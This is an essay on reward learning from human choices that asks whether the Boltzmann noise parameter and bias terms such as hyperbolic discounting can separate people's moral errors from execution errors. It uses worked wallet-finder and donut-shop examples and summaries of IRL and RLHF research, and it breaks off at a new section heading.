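# Whether the noise and bias terms of human choice models can absorb moral error

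## What a choice model contains, and what a moral error is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person values from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome or action, and the system looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, researchers start with the behaviour and look for the reward function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to work on optimal control in 1964 and its arrival in AI to a paper by Ng and Russell in 2000.

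Early methods for learning a reward from human behavior assumed that people act optimally. But people forget things, give in to temptation and act on bad information, and a method that assumes optimality will infer preferences from those lapses. Later methods add a noise or bias term, which allows for behavior that falls short of what the person values. If this term can explain why someone who values her health keeps smoking, perhaps it can also explain why people with bad values do wrong, so that the learned reward is good even where their values are not. The answer depends on what the term does in the model and on what one means by bad values.

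### From conduct back to reward

A choice model has two parts, a reward function and a rule that turns rewards into probabilities of actions. For example, someone who finds a wallet with the owner's address inside can return it or keep it. The reward function represents how much each option is worth to her, and the rule uses those values to give the probability that she chooses each one.

Inference runs this machinery backwards. The researcher starts with a range of candidate reward functions, some on which returning the wallet is worth more to her and some on which keeping it is, and gives each a prior probability. For each candidate a program works out how probable the observed conduct would be if that candidate were the true one. It then multiplies the two figures and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

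P(R | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | R) × P(R)

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes this as inverting a model of decision-making. If she keeps the wallet, the candidates that rank keeping it higher become more probable, by an amount that depends on the rule.

The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, which also goes by the names softmax and noisy rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value:

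P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of action a, including what it leads to later, and the sum runs over every action b open to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choice follows value. At zero the values drop out and all options are equally likely; as β grows, the probability piles up on the best one. In between, the person usually picks the better thing and sometimes doesn't, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. (Some papers write α for β, and some use the temperature, 1/β.)

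The formula covers observed behaviour, and its two-option case also describes a person choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, uses this kind of data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decision-making, and notes that reward learning usually treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

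This kind of noise has no systematic bias, so when β is above zero, the better option is always the more likely choice. A person who repeatedly picks the worse option therefore appears to prefer it. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that allows only for random error might predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values.

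A bias term supplies the direction. It makes conduct depart from the reward in a systematic way, for instance by giving the person an inflated taste for whatever is close at hand, or a false picture of her surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this in its most general form. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

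π = p(R)

They write that the planner "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". Boltzmann choice with a particular β is one planner, and Boltzmann choice by a person who overrates the near future is another. The observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R.

A system that only has to imitate people doesn't need to separate them, because a record of people's conduct, lapses included, would be enough. *What is ambitious value learning?* sets a higher aim, which is to find a utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a system pursuing it could do better by people than they do by themselves. One reply to the essay adds that this takes a good model of the mistakes people make. The result would then depend heavily on what counts as a mistake.

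### Five people who keep a wallet

Suppose the wallet doesn't go back. The observer has one act on record, and at least five different people could have produced it.

The forgetful finder means to return the wallet but puts it in a coat pocket and forgets about it. The tempted finder also believes she should return it, but she looks at the cash, keeps it, and is sorry the next day. The mistaken finder thinks the wallet is hers because it is the same make and colour as her own. The untroubled finder knows whose it is but sees nothing wrong in keeping it, because it is her settled view that what people drop belongs to whoever picks it up. The spiteful finder has no particular use for the money but enjoys the thought of the owner searching his pockets.

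With the forgetful, tempted and mistaken finders, something goes wrong between the values and the act. Each would by her own lights rather have returned the wallet. These are execution errors: failures to do what one's own values recommend, through a slip, temptation, poor planning or a false factual belief. Nothing goes wrong on the way from values to act in the untroubled finder or the spiteful one. Both do what they set out to do, and do it competently. Theirs is a moral error, which means valuing the wrong things, or holding a wrong view of what is right, however well one acts on it. (The two are not quite alike. The untroubled finder has a false opinion and may bear the owner no ill will at all, whereas the spiteful finder might even agree that keeping the wallet is wrong, and not care.)

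Aristotle draws this distinction in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The person who lacks self-control acts against his deliberate choice and tends to regret it, while the vicious person acts in accordance with his choice and stands by it. Aristotle adds that the two conditions lead to similar actions, which makes them hard to tell apart from the actions alone. Book 3 makes a related distinction between two kinds of ignorance. A man who kills someone with a drink meant to save him is ignorant of the particulars of his action, and Aristotle allows him pity and pardon. But people get blame for ignorance of "the universal", which is ignorance of what one should and should not do.

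The human failings that IRL researchers try to model are mostly on one side of this line. Evans and colleagues model false beliefs and time inconsistency, the habit of making plans and later abandoning them. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention loss aversion, forgetfulness and limited planning. These are the failings of the forgetful, tempted and mistaken finders, and neither paper lists cruelty as a bias.

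The line is less sharp than the five finders make it look, partly because of ignorance. The mistaken finder also has a false moral belief, that it is all right to keep this wallet, but she holds it because of a factual mistake and would drop it if the mistake were corrected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a parallel case, in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, he acted from factual ignorance. If he knew what it did but saw nothing wrong in hurting her because he grew up in a deeply sexist society, he acted from moral ignorance. The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* call normative ignorance "impure" when it stems from a factual mistake and "pure" when it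 does not. Only the pure kind is a moral error in the sense used here.

The same notes distinguish acting from ignorance, where the person would have acted differently had she known, from acting merely while ignorant, where she would have done the same anyway. Suppose the mistaken finder opens the wallet at home, sees a stranger's face on the driving licence, and doesn't care. Her false belief made no difference to what she did. She is like the untroubled finder, and a model that explains her conduct by the false belief assigns her values she doesn't have. Ignorance can also be convenient, as when a finder avoids looking inside because she would rather not know.

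*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because he believes it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should serve what he actually wants or what he would want if his beliefs were accurate. Counting false factual beliefs as execution errors means choosing the second option, which is natural but not required.

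The description of the tempted finder assumes that she really thought it better to return the wallet. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out, denied that someone who thought this could freely fail to return it. He held that sincerely accepting that one ought to do something now involves doing it, if one can. So the tempted finder either could not resist or was only paying lip service to what other people would say she ought to do. On this view, if she could have returned the wallet, her conduct reveals her real principles. She valued the money more, so a bias term for temptation has nothing to correct.

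The entry cites J. L. Austin against this view. Austin imagines being at dinner, where an ice-cream bombe has exactly one segment for each person, and taking two. He may be acting against his principles, but he does not snatch the food or wolf it down. He says people often succumb "with calm and even with finesse". That seems a truer picture of most lapses than Hare's, and it allows for the tempted finder as described. However, it does not show how to tell a lapse from a preference in a particular case. The finder's regret is good evidence of a lapse but not decisive, since she may have changed her mind overnight.

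### Absorbing an error

The observer in the wallet example has one kept wallet on record and a choice model to fit. One explanation is that the woman kept the wallet because keeping it was worth more to her than returning it, which places the error in the reward. Another is that returning it was worth more to her, but noise or bias led her to keep it anyway. A noise or bias term absorbs an error when the fitted model attributes the conduct to that term and leaves the error out of the reward, as in the second explanation.

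Absorption is a fact about the fitted model and does not guarantee that the model is right about the person. A model with only a noise term may fail to absorb the lapses of the smoker who wishes to quit, and would then treat them as evidence that he likes cigarettes. Conversely, a model with a strong enough temptation term could absorb what the spiteful finder did and yield a reward on which she really wanted to return the wallet. That reward would look free of moral error but would describe her falsely. How much this matters depends on what the reward is for.

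### What the learned reward is meant to be

The learned reward can be meant to represent either what the person in fact values, on a descriptive reading, or what is right or good, on a normative one. The phrase "human values" can mean either, and writers on value learning easily switch between the two. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant responds to doubts about whether people have a "true utility function" by proposing to speak instead of one that encodes "the optimal actions to take for the best possible universe". Finding that function requires knowing what makes a universe best, whereas a person's own utility function, if she has one, is a fact about her. Another participant objects that he cannot see how to make either phrase operational, and the reply concedes that the talk was normative.

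The choice of target changes which finders have made an error. If the wallet ought to be returned, as nearly everyone would assume, then all five finders err on the normative reading, but only the forgetful, tempted and mistaken finders err on the descriptive reading. The untroubled finder does the wrong thing while acting in line with her own values. An act can also be an error only on the descriptive reading. If the spiteful finder means to keep the wallet but accidentally leaves it on a lost-property counter, and the owner gets it back, she has made an error by her own values even though the wallet ended up where it should.

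In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) draw a related distinction between "mimetic" alignment, which imitates what people do, say or prefer, and "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to normative concepts such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions. They object to the premise that machines ought to have our values, partly because most people's behaviour includes a small but significant amount of cheating. Some people cheat against their own values, and a model that strips out execution errors would keep their cheating out of the reward without any appeal to ethics. The objection still holds for people who are at ease with their cheating.

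Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, also conflates two gaps, one between what a person chooses and what she values, and another between what she values and what is right. He argues that the same recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that no further behavioural data can settle the matter, because what someone chose and what someone ought to choose are logically distinct. But telling a misunderstanding from a commitment is a question about what the person values. Evidence such as what she does after someone corrects her can bear on that question, provided the researcher assumes something about how her values lead to action. Further observation of her can show only what she values, not whether those values are right.

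In practice, the material for that step often comes from the people who run the experiment. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to move through crowds by watching pedestrians. It learned good manners because its builders had chosen pedestrians who had them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" among the jostling crowds of a New York street. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues more generally that if trainers keep a machine away from behaviour they consider unethical, its norms rest on the trainers' principles and no longer on observed human values.

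A noise or bias term can reflect a modeller's principles in the same way. Any model fitted to the untroubled finder or the spiteful one has to account for the kept wallet. It may put their wrong values in the reward, or it may treat the conduct as noise or bias. The cause may be the data, or a decision made before seeing any data about what counts as a mistake. So for each model we need to ask where it puts the wrong values and why.

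## The noise parameter: can wrong conduct be counted as randomness?

The simplest model to test is Boltzmann choice with a reward, a value of β and no bias term. If wrong conduct can count as randomness, a researcher could fit this model to people who do wrong and still infer a reward that favours doing right. Whether this is possible depends mostly on the algebra of the rule and partly on what one takes the noise to be, which the people who developed the rule understood differently.

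### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from an assumption about odds. Suppose a woman offered a choice of tea or coffee takes tea three times out of four. Luce assumed that if juice were also offered, she might choose both tea and coffee less often, but she would still choose tea three times as often as coffee. If the same holds for every pair of options, each option can be given a positive weight so that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Writing each weight as exp(β·V) gives the Boltzmann rule. The assumption does not explain why her choices vary.

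The economist Daniel McFadden writes in Access Magazine that he drew on Luce and other psychologists to derive choice probabilities from a distribution of tastes. According to the Nobel Prize's short biography, *Daniel L. McFadden*, he developed the method in the 1970s, and it helped to predict how many people would use public transport. In an interview with the bank UBS, he gives the example of red cars, which some people value highly and others don't. He calls these "random preferences", but the buyers in the example have different tastes and aren't choosing at random.

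Economists call this random utility. The utility of an option has two parts:

U(a) = V(a) + ε(a)

V(a) is the part that the researcher can work out from what she has observed, and ε(a) is everything else. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* describes the second part as random "from the researcher's point of view". The chooser just takes the option with the highest total. If the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and the probability of choosing a over b is

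P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(V(a) − V(b))))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives it this way for people comparing chatbot answers. A large β means the unseen part matters little compared with the part the researcher can see.

Noise of this kind isn't always a mistake. Someone who returns most of the wallets she finds might keep one because its owner lives two hours away, a distance the researcher didn't record. Her choice counts as noise in the model even though she did what she valued most.

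The rule entered IRL through a different derivation. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted a reward function that would explain the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using GPS records covering more than 100,000 miles. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the observed mix of road types, speeds and turns. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond that match. Under it, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. They present the method as a way to handle "noise and imperfect behavior", so here the noise includes people's failings.

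Much of the later work on reward learning treats the noise as failure. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of the "inability to optimize the ground-truth reward function". But the formula gives the same probabilities whether or not the noise is failure, so no record of choices can show which interpretation is right. Researchers who treat the noise as error are therefore making an additional assumption.

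### Why the most frequent choice looks like the most valued

Take any two options and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. The sums underneath cancel, which leaves

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β·(V(a) − V(b)))

For any positive β, the right-hand side is greater than 1 exactly when a is worth more than b, so the better option is always the more likely one. When a researcher fits the model to a long record of one repeated choice and lets each option take its own value, the option the person chose most often is estimated to be the one she values most.

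This limits what noise can absorb. If someone returns 80 wallets out of 100, the reward inferred from her choices favours returning them, and the 20 she kept count as noise. This describes her fairly if she is the forgetful finder.

But suppose that the 20 wallets the finder kept all belonged to immigrants and the 80 she returned did not, because she keeps every immigrant's wallet on principle and returns everyone else's. If the researcher recorded nothing about the owners, the model fits just as well as before and treats a settled prejudice as noise. Once the researcher adds the owners' origins, a model that lets the value of returning a wallet depend on its owner will put the prejudice in the reward. So whether a wrong looks occasional depends partly on how finely the researcher describes the situation. The coarser model absorbed the error only because the researcher had missed a pattern,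 and its reward misdescribes the finder.

The ordering result has one technical exception, because it holds only for the options that the rule compares, and these need not be whole courses of action. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that applies the rule junction by junction gives the separate route half the probability and the other two a quarter each. The separate route could be slightly worse than the others and still be the most probable. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to whole routes. The exception doesn't affect the wallet cases, because each involves a single decision.

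### Eighty wallets out of a hundred

Now take a finder who keeps 80 wallets out of 100. Her odds of keeping a wallet are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386. The model fits her best when

β·(V(keep) − V(return)) = 1.386

If β is 1, the model assigns her a reward 1.386 higher for keeping a wallet than for returning it, so it accounts for her wrong conduct through the reward.

The researcher could reject this, fix the reward so that returning is worth 1 more than keeping, and leave β to explain the rest. The difference in the equation is then −1, so β has to be −1.386. The fit is as good as before, but a negative β means that the worse an option is by the person's own standards, the more likely she is to choose it. If returning wallets mattered more to her, she would keep even more of them. This is no longer randomness, because her choices systematically favor the worse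 option. If the same β governed the rest of her life, she would also tend to choose the spoiled food and the longer way home. The researcher could avoid that by making β negative for wallets alone, but β would then be a bias term for wallets rather than a noise term.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) both restrict β to zero or more, which rules this out. With that restriction, and with the reward still fixed in favour of returning, the best available value is zero. Every wallet becomes a coin toss. The cost shows up in the log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what she actually did:

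β = 0: 100·ln(0.5) = −69.3

β = −1.386, or a reward that favours keeping: 80·ln(0.8) + 20·ln(0.2) = −50.0

The difference is about 19 units, so her record is roughly 230 million times more probable with the best-fitting preference for keeping wallets than if she tosses a coin. A strong enough prior in favour of the honest reward could outweigh this, but another hundred wallets with the same split would square the ratio. When β is zero, the reward has no effect on the predictions, so any other reward would fit equally well and the honest reward would have come entirely from the researcher.

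### Only the product shows

The fit depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so a β of 1.386 with a difference of 1 gives the same probabilities as a β of 13.86 with a difference of 0.1. The model therefore can't distinguish someone with a strong preference who chooses inconsistently from someone with a faint preference who chooses consistently. Reversing both signs also leaves the fit unchanged, so the finder who tends to choose what he values less fits as well as the one who likes keeping wallets.

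Researchers therefore have to get β from somewhere else or do without it. Ziebart and colleagues' formula has no separate β, so the learned reward weights include it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each participant her own β. Its procedure first recovers only the product of β and her preferences, so it needs to divide by a separate estimate of β to isolate the preferences.

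Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β by giving a person a known reward to pursue and observing how well she pursued it. They then used the fitted β to interpret her conduct when the reward was unknown. Their main setting was a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with each colour worth a certain number of points. The simulated people gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards and then five more on an unknown one.

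Some of these simulated people had systematic biases. Myopic ones gave too little weight to later rewards. Those with an "extremal" bias attended to the most intense moment of an experience and neglected the rest. Optimistic ones overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimistic ones underestimated it. Ghosal and colleagues compared three ways of inferring the reward. The default method set β to 1, the fitted method used the calibrated β, and the oracle method used a correct model of the bias.

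They scored each method by its regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward does as well as acting on the true one and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. For demonstrations from people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle, though the margins of error for the last two overlap. Fitting β also helped with myopia and extremal bias separately, though often less than knowing the bias did, but it did not help with optimism.

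Part of the explanation is that a myopic person's fitted β was nearly the same whichever reward she was pursuing, so the calibrated value carried over to the new task. For optimistic people, β varied more between rewards, and when the bias was strong, no reward combined with Boltzmann noise described their conduct well. The Boltzmann model fitted the conduct of very myopic people closely, but it did so about equally well under every candidate reward, so the fit did little to identify the true one.

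A parameter for undirected noise can also help with directed bias. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of her true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a lower β leaves the true reward more plausible. The default method did better on myopic demonstrations when they lowered its β to 0.5, and worse when they raised it to 5. The fitted β makes the system give misleading conduct less weight, but it cannot reverse what that conduct suggests. They considered only positive values of β in their exact calculations.

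Calibrating β makes it harder to discount bad values as noise. Suppose a researcher tells the untroubled finder, who sees nothing wrong in keeping what others drop, to play a game that awards points for returning wallets. She plays it perfectly and gets a high β. When she later keeps real wallets, her high β makes each one stronger evidence that she values keeping them. The forgetful finder leaves the game's wallets in her coat and gets a low β, so the model discounts her real lapses. A well-measured β therefore helps separate execution error from moral error by leaving the moral error in the reward.

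The researchers supplied the rewards, so nothing in the experiments could have counted as a moral error. This includes their study with seven human participants, who saw on the screen what each colour was worth. Participants steered the marker under time pressure, and it kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Fitting β significantly improved inference from these demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons between two finished paths (p = 0.34), which participants judged almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational, since a robot might then misread what people intend.

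A more accurate model of people would not remove moral error from the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how mistakes in the assumed human model affect the inferred reward. In the worst case, a tiny mistake can produce a huge error. But the paper also proves that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average mismatch between the model and the person. The condition roughly requires that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate becomes more valuable to her. The error is measured from the demonstrator's own reward, so if the demonstrator is the untroubled finder, improving the model brings the learned reward closer to one that favours keeping wallets.

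### A hundred people

So far each model has described one person. When a model pools many people's choices, it can much more easily mistake settled values for noise. Suppose that 100 people each find one wallet. Ninety would always return it, ten would always keep it, and all of them act exactly as they mean to. A researcher fits one reward and one β to the whole group. The odds of returning are nine to one, so the product of β and the difference in value between returning and keeping is ln(9), or about 2.197. The fitted reward favours returning, so the model counts the ten kept wallets as noise and treats everyone as an honest person with a 10 per cent chance of slipping.

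This absorbs moral error, and the learned reward looks good. With only one wallet per person, the researcher can't detect the mistake, because a hundred people who each keep a wallet a tenth of the time produce the same expected totals as ninety who never keep one and ten who always do.

Repeated choices can show whether keeping a wallet is random. If everyone finds ten wallets, the pooled model predicts that about 35 of the 100 people will return all ten and that most of the others will keep one or two. The probability that any particular person keeps all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But the researcher finds that ninety people returned every wallet and ten kept every wallet. Those ten are too consistent for their conduct to be noise, though it could still come from a stable weakness, since a finder who always gives in to temptation would also keep every wallet.

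The good result also depended on which side had the numbers. If ninety people keep their wallets and ten return them, the log-odds are again 2.197, now in favour of keeping, and the ten honest people become the noise. The same arithmetic would erase a handful of abolitionists in a slaveholding town. Pooling favours whatever most people do, and it improves the learned values only where most people are already right. (Averaging the verdicts of many moral judges raises a related problem.)

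Pooling has long been part of IRL. Ziebart and colleagues aimed to learn the taxi drivers' "collective utility function", using a single set of weights for all 25. If one driver avoided motorways out of fear and another out of thrift, both choices appeared only as departures from the common pattern. That may be acceptable for recommending routes.

### One β for each person

Recent work often keeps the shared reward but lets β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β for each comparison, according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate a common reward for the items the workers compare and a β between −1 and 1 for each paid worker. A worker at 1 is ideal, one at 0 answers at random, and one at −1 is "adversarial".

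Their largest real dataset contains about 250,000 judgements by 4,091 workers on which of two faces is older. Estimating a β for each worker made little difference on the original data, with accuracy of 79.21 per cent compared with 79.01 per cent for a simple model without it. It made much more difference once they added artificial workers who answered at random, always favoured one side of the screen or deliberately gave the wrong answer. As these rose to 44 per cent of all workers, the simple model's performance fell substantially, while models with a β for each worker were among those whose performance fell least.

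If a researcher applied this method to the hundred finders with ten wallets each, the ninety would get a positive β and the ten a negative one, and the shared reward would favour returning wallets. The reliability parameter would absorb the ten people's regular and deliberate wrongdoing, which ordinary noise could not do. But the model would then represent them as people who share everyone else's values and act against them.

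The method also needs a way to decide which group is adversarial. Shejole and colleagues centre the rewards on zero and rescale them to a standard size. This fixes the scale but not the sign, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β gives the same probabilities. Something else has to determine the sign, for instance an assumption that most workers are reliable. That assumption is reasonable for faces, and the researchers can check it because each person in the photographs has an actual age. For the wallets, it would make the majority right by assumption, so in the town where ninety people keep what they find, the ten honest people would be classed as adversaries.

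The same difficulty arises when β depends on facts about the person. Econometricians have long had models of this kind, and the lecture slides *Modeling Heterogeneity* describe one in which the scale of the noise depends on characteristics such as age, sex and income. Liu and colleagues model feedback on chatbot answers in a similar way, with one reward for everybody and a rationality level that depends on a person's context, such as age or gender. They interpret a level of zero or below as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. They can separate rationality from reward only by assuming that part of the formula for rationality is known in advance.

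Liu and colleagues motivate this with a dataset of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who differ in religion and education, among other things. Some of those people will be careless or poorly informed, and a model that allows for this should learn more from the others. But if one group consistently prefers different answers because it has different values, a model with a single reward can represent the disagreement only as lower or negative rationality, even if both groups are equally careful.

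*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* gives each person a separate reward instead. It learns a small set of basic reward functions that everyone shares, and describes each person by the weight she gives each one. A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. If one of the basic functions captures the difference between returning a wallet and keeping it, the ten keepers get rewards that favour keeping it, and the honest ten in the other town get rewards that favour returning it. Whoever combines these rewards afterwards can still give the keepers less weight, but would have to defend that as a moral decision.

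## A named bias: inferring values from someone who gives in to temptation

With noise alone, the better option is always the more likely one, so a noise term can't explain someone who gives in to temptation most of the time. The model also needs a bias that pushes choices in a particular direction. Evans and colleagues included two in their model, a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand and the possibility of false beliefs. Each produces particular patterns of conduct, and the model can explain a wrong act without placing the error in the reward function only if the act fits one of those patterns.

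### Why people abandon their plans

People usually give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d has the weight

1 / (1 + k·d)

where k sets how steeply the weight falls. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. With k at 1 and the delay in days, her first choice is between 100 and 55, and her second is between 3.23 and 3.44. When the thirtieth day arrives she faces the first choice again, and takes the $100.

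Most work in IRL assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for every day of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a reversal. They add that extensive behavioural research suggests hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

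What a hyperbolic discounter does also depends on whether she sees the reversal coming. In Evans and colleagues' model, the expected value of an action a at delay d is

EU(a, d) = R(a) / (1 + k·d) + E[EU(a′, d + 1)]

where a′ is the action she expects to take next. A "naive" agent predicts a′ as though she will still be looking at her options from today's distance. A "sophisticated" agent predicts it with the delay reset to zero, which is how she will actually choose when she gets there. Both then pick their current action by the Boltzmann rule.

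### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues put two such agents on a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes the farther donut branch and she stops to eat there. Her route is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because if she preferred the cafe she would have kept walking, and if she preferred donuts she would have gone to the nearer branch. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donuts, and she eats at the cafe.

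An example with invented numbers shows how much these routes reveal. Suppose a donut is worth 12, the cafe is worth 33 and k is 1. The nearer donut branch is two steps from the start. The further one is three steps along the road to the cafe, which is five steps from the start. At the start the cafe is worth 33/6, or 5.5, and the nearest donut is worth 12/3, or 4, so Alice heads for the cafe. At the door of the further branch, the donut is worth 12 and the cafe, still two steps away, is worth 11, so she buys the donut. Beth foresees this and considers a seven-step detour to the cafe. By that route the cafe is worth 33/8, or about 4.1, which is still slightly more than the nearest donut, so she takes the detour.

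We can now infer the cafe's value from the routes, keeping the donut at 12 and leaving out noise. Alice's route makes sense only if the cafe is worth between 24 and 36 to her. Below that range she would have gone straight to the nearer donut, and above it she would have resisted the further one. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 32 and 36. Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern in the posterior they computed for Alice. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, but not too much more.

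Their program considered combinations of rewards, beliefs, k and β, along with whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. It started from a uniform prior over a bounded range for each and updated on the observed route, so it compared temptation with other explanations, including the possibility that Alice is just very erratic.

In their best-known example, the agent makes three trips, eating at the Donut Store twice and at the cafe once. On the trip to the cafe she took Beth's detour, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she prefers the cafe. When Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior, this probability rose. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. A probability of 0.59 only mildly favours the cafe, but a model with only ordinary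 Boltzmann noise could not have favoured the option she chose less often.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, then rated several explanations for each route. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation for Beth's.

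The second experiment left out the earlier trips and allowed that the agent might be misinformed. Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They gave temptation as an explanation less often than false beliefs or plain preferences, such as Alice not knowing the nearer branch was open or liking the further one better. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the choice only for a narrow range of rewards. In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent (plus or minus 7) thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split.

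These experiments test whether the model infers values from behavior as people do, but they can't show whether either inference is correct, because Alice is fictional and can't be asked what she values. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard for judging these inferences as a priority for later work.

### The signature of a lapse

Where the method works, it works because the bias varies in strength. The bias is weaker when the reward is further away, so a tempted person makes one choice in advance and another when the reward is within reach. If she knows this about herself, she may go out of her way to avoid the temptation. A false belief can be detected because she acts differently once someone corrects it. In each case, the researcher can compare the choices she makes when the bias is weak or absent with her other choices.

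A cruel remark can take the place of the donut. Tom wants dinner with his brother to go well, but halfway through he thinks of a cutting joke and makes it. The joke is satisfying at once and his brother's goodwill matters later, so a hyperbolic discounter can value the goodwill more and still make the joke. Tom's other conduct supports this explanation. He promised his wife beforehand that he would behave, and at the next dinner he sits at the far end of the table. The model can give him a reward that favours kindness and explain the joke by discounting.

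Victor thinks of his joke a week ahead, rehearses it, and takes the seat opposite his brother. Suppose he would enjoy the benefits of his brother's goodwill two days after the dinner. From seven days away, a discounter plans the joke only if goodwill is worth less than (1 + 9k)/(1 + 7k) times as much as the joke. With k at 1 that is 1.25 times, and however large k becomes it stays below 9/7, or about 1.29. If Victor plans a month ahead the limit is about 1.07. Discounting therefore can't turn a man who plans cruelty into one who mostly cares about his brother, and if Victor makes a habit of this, noise can't either. The model gives him a cruel reward, which is an accurate description of what he values. (The limit loosens if the benefits of kindness are years away, so steep discounting could excuse some planned cruelty.)

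This kind of evidence can also count against kindness. Suppose Victor arrives with his joke ready, sees how tired his brother looks, and can't go through with it. On the way home he is annoyed with himself. He made a plan, abandoned it at the last moment and regretted it, just as Tom did, so the model could treat his pity as the temptation and cruelty as his real preference.

It does so because Evans and colleagues identify a person's preferences with her undiscounted rewards, which usually means siding with the self that made the plan. Skalse and Abate observe that when someone's preferences change over time, it is no longer unambiguous which way of acting is better for her. Siding with the planner is a normative assumption. It seems right for donuts, but in Victor's case it favours the worse of his two selves.

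Even a clear reversal does not determine the reward. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. With k = 1 and one time step between each, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 before joining, so a naive agent joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home.

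But someone with quite different values would act the same way. Suppose she gets 1 from the pleasure of joining, loses 1 by exercising and gains nothing from being fit. Joining is again worth 1 more than not joining, and exercising is again worth 1 less than going home, so the Boltzmann rule gives the same probabilities at every β. Without discounting, the first person would do best to exercise, and the second to join and go home.

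Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in nearly every environment where episodes end, even if the researcher has unlimited data. Evans and colleagues limit the problem by considering only rewards attached to the restaurants. If they had also allowed rewards for setting out towards a place, they could have explained Alice's behaviour by supposing that she enjoys setting out for healthy restaurants. Similarly, Tom might enjoy making kind resolutions without caring much about his brother.

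### Wrongs that rest on a false belief

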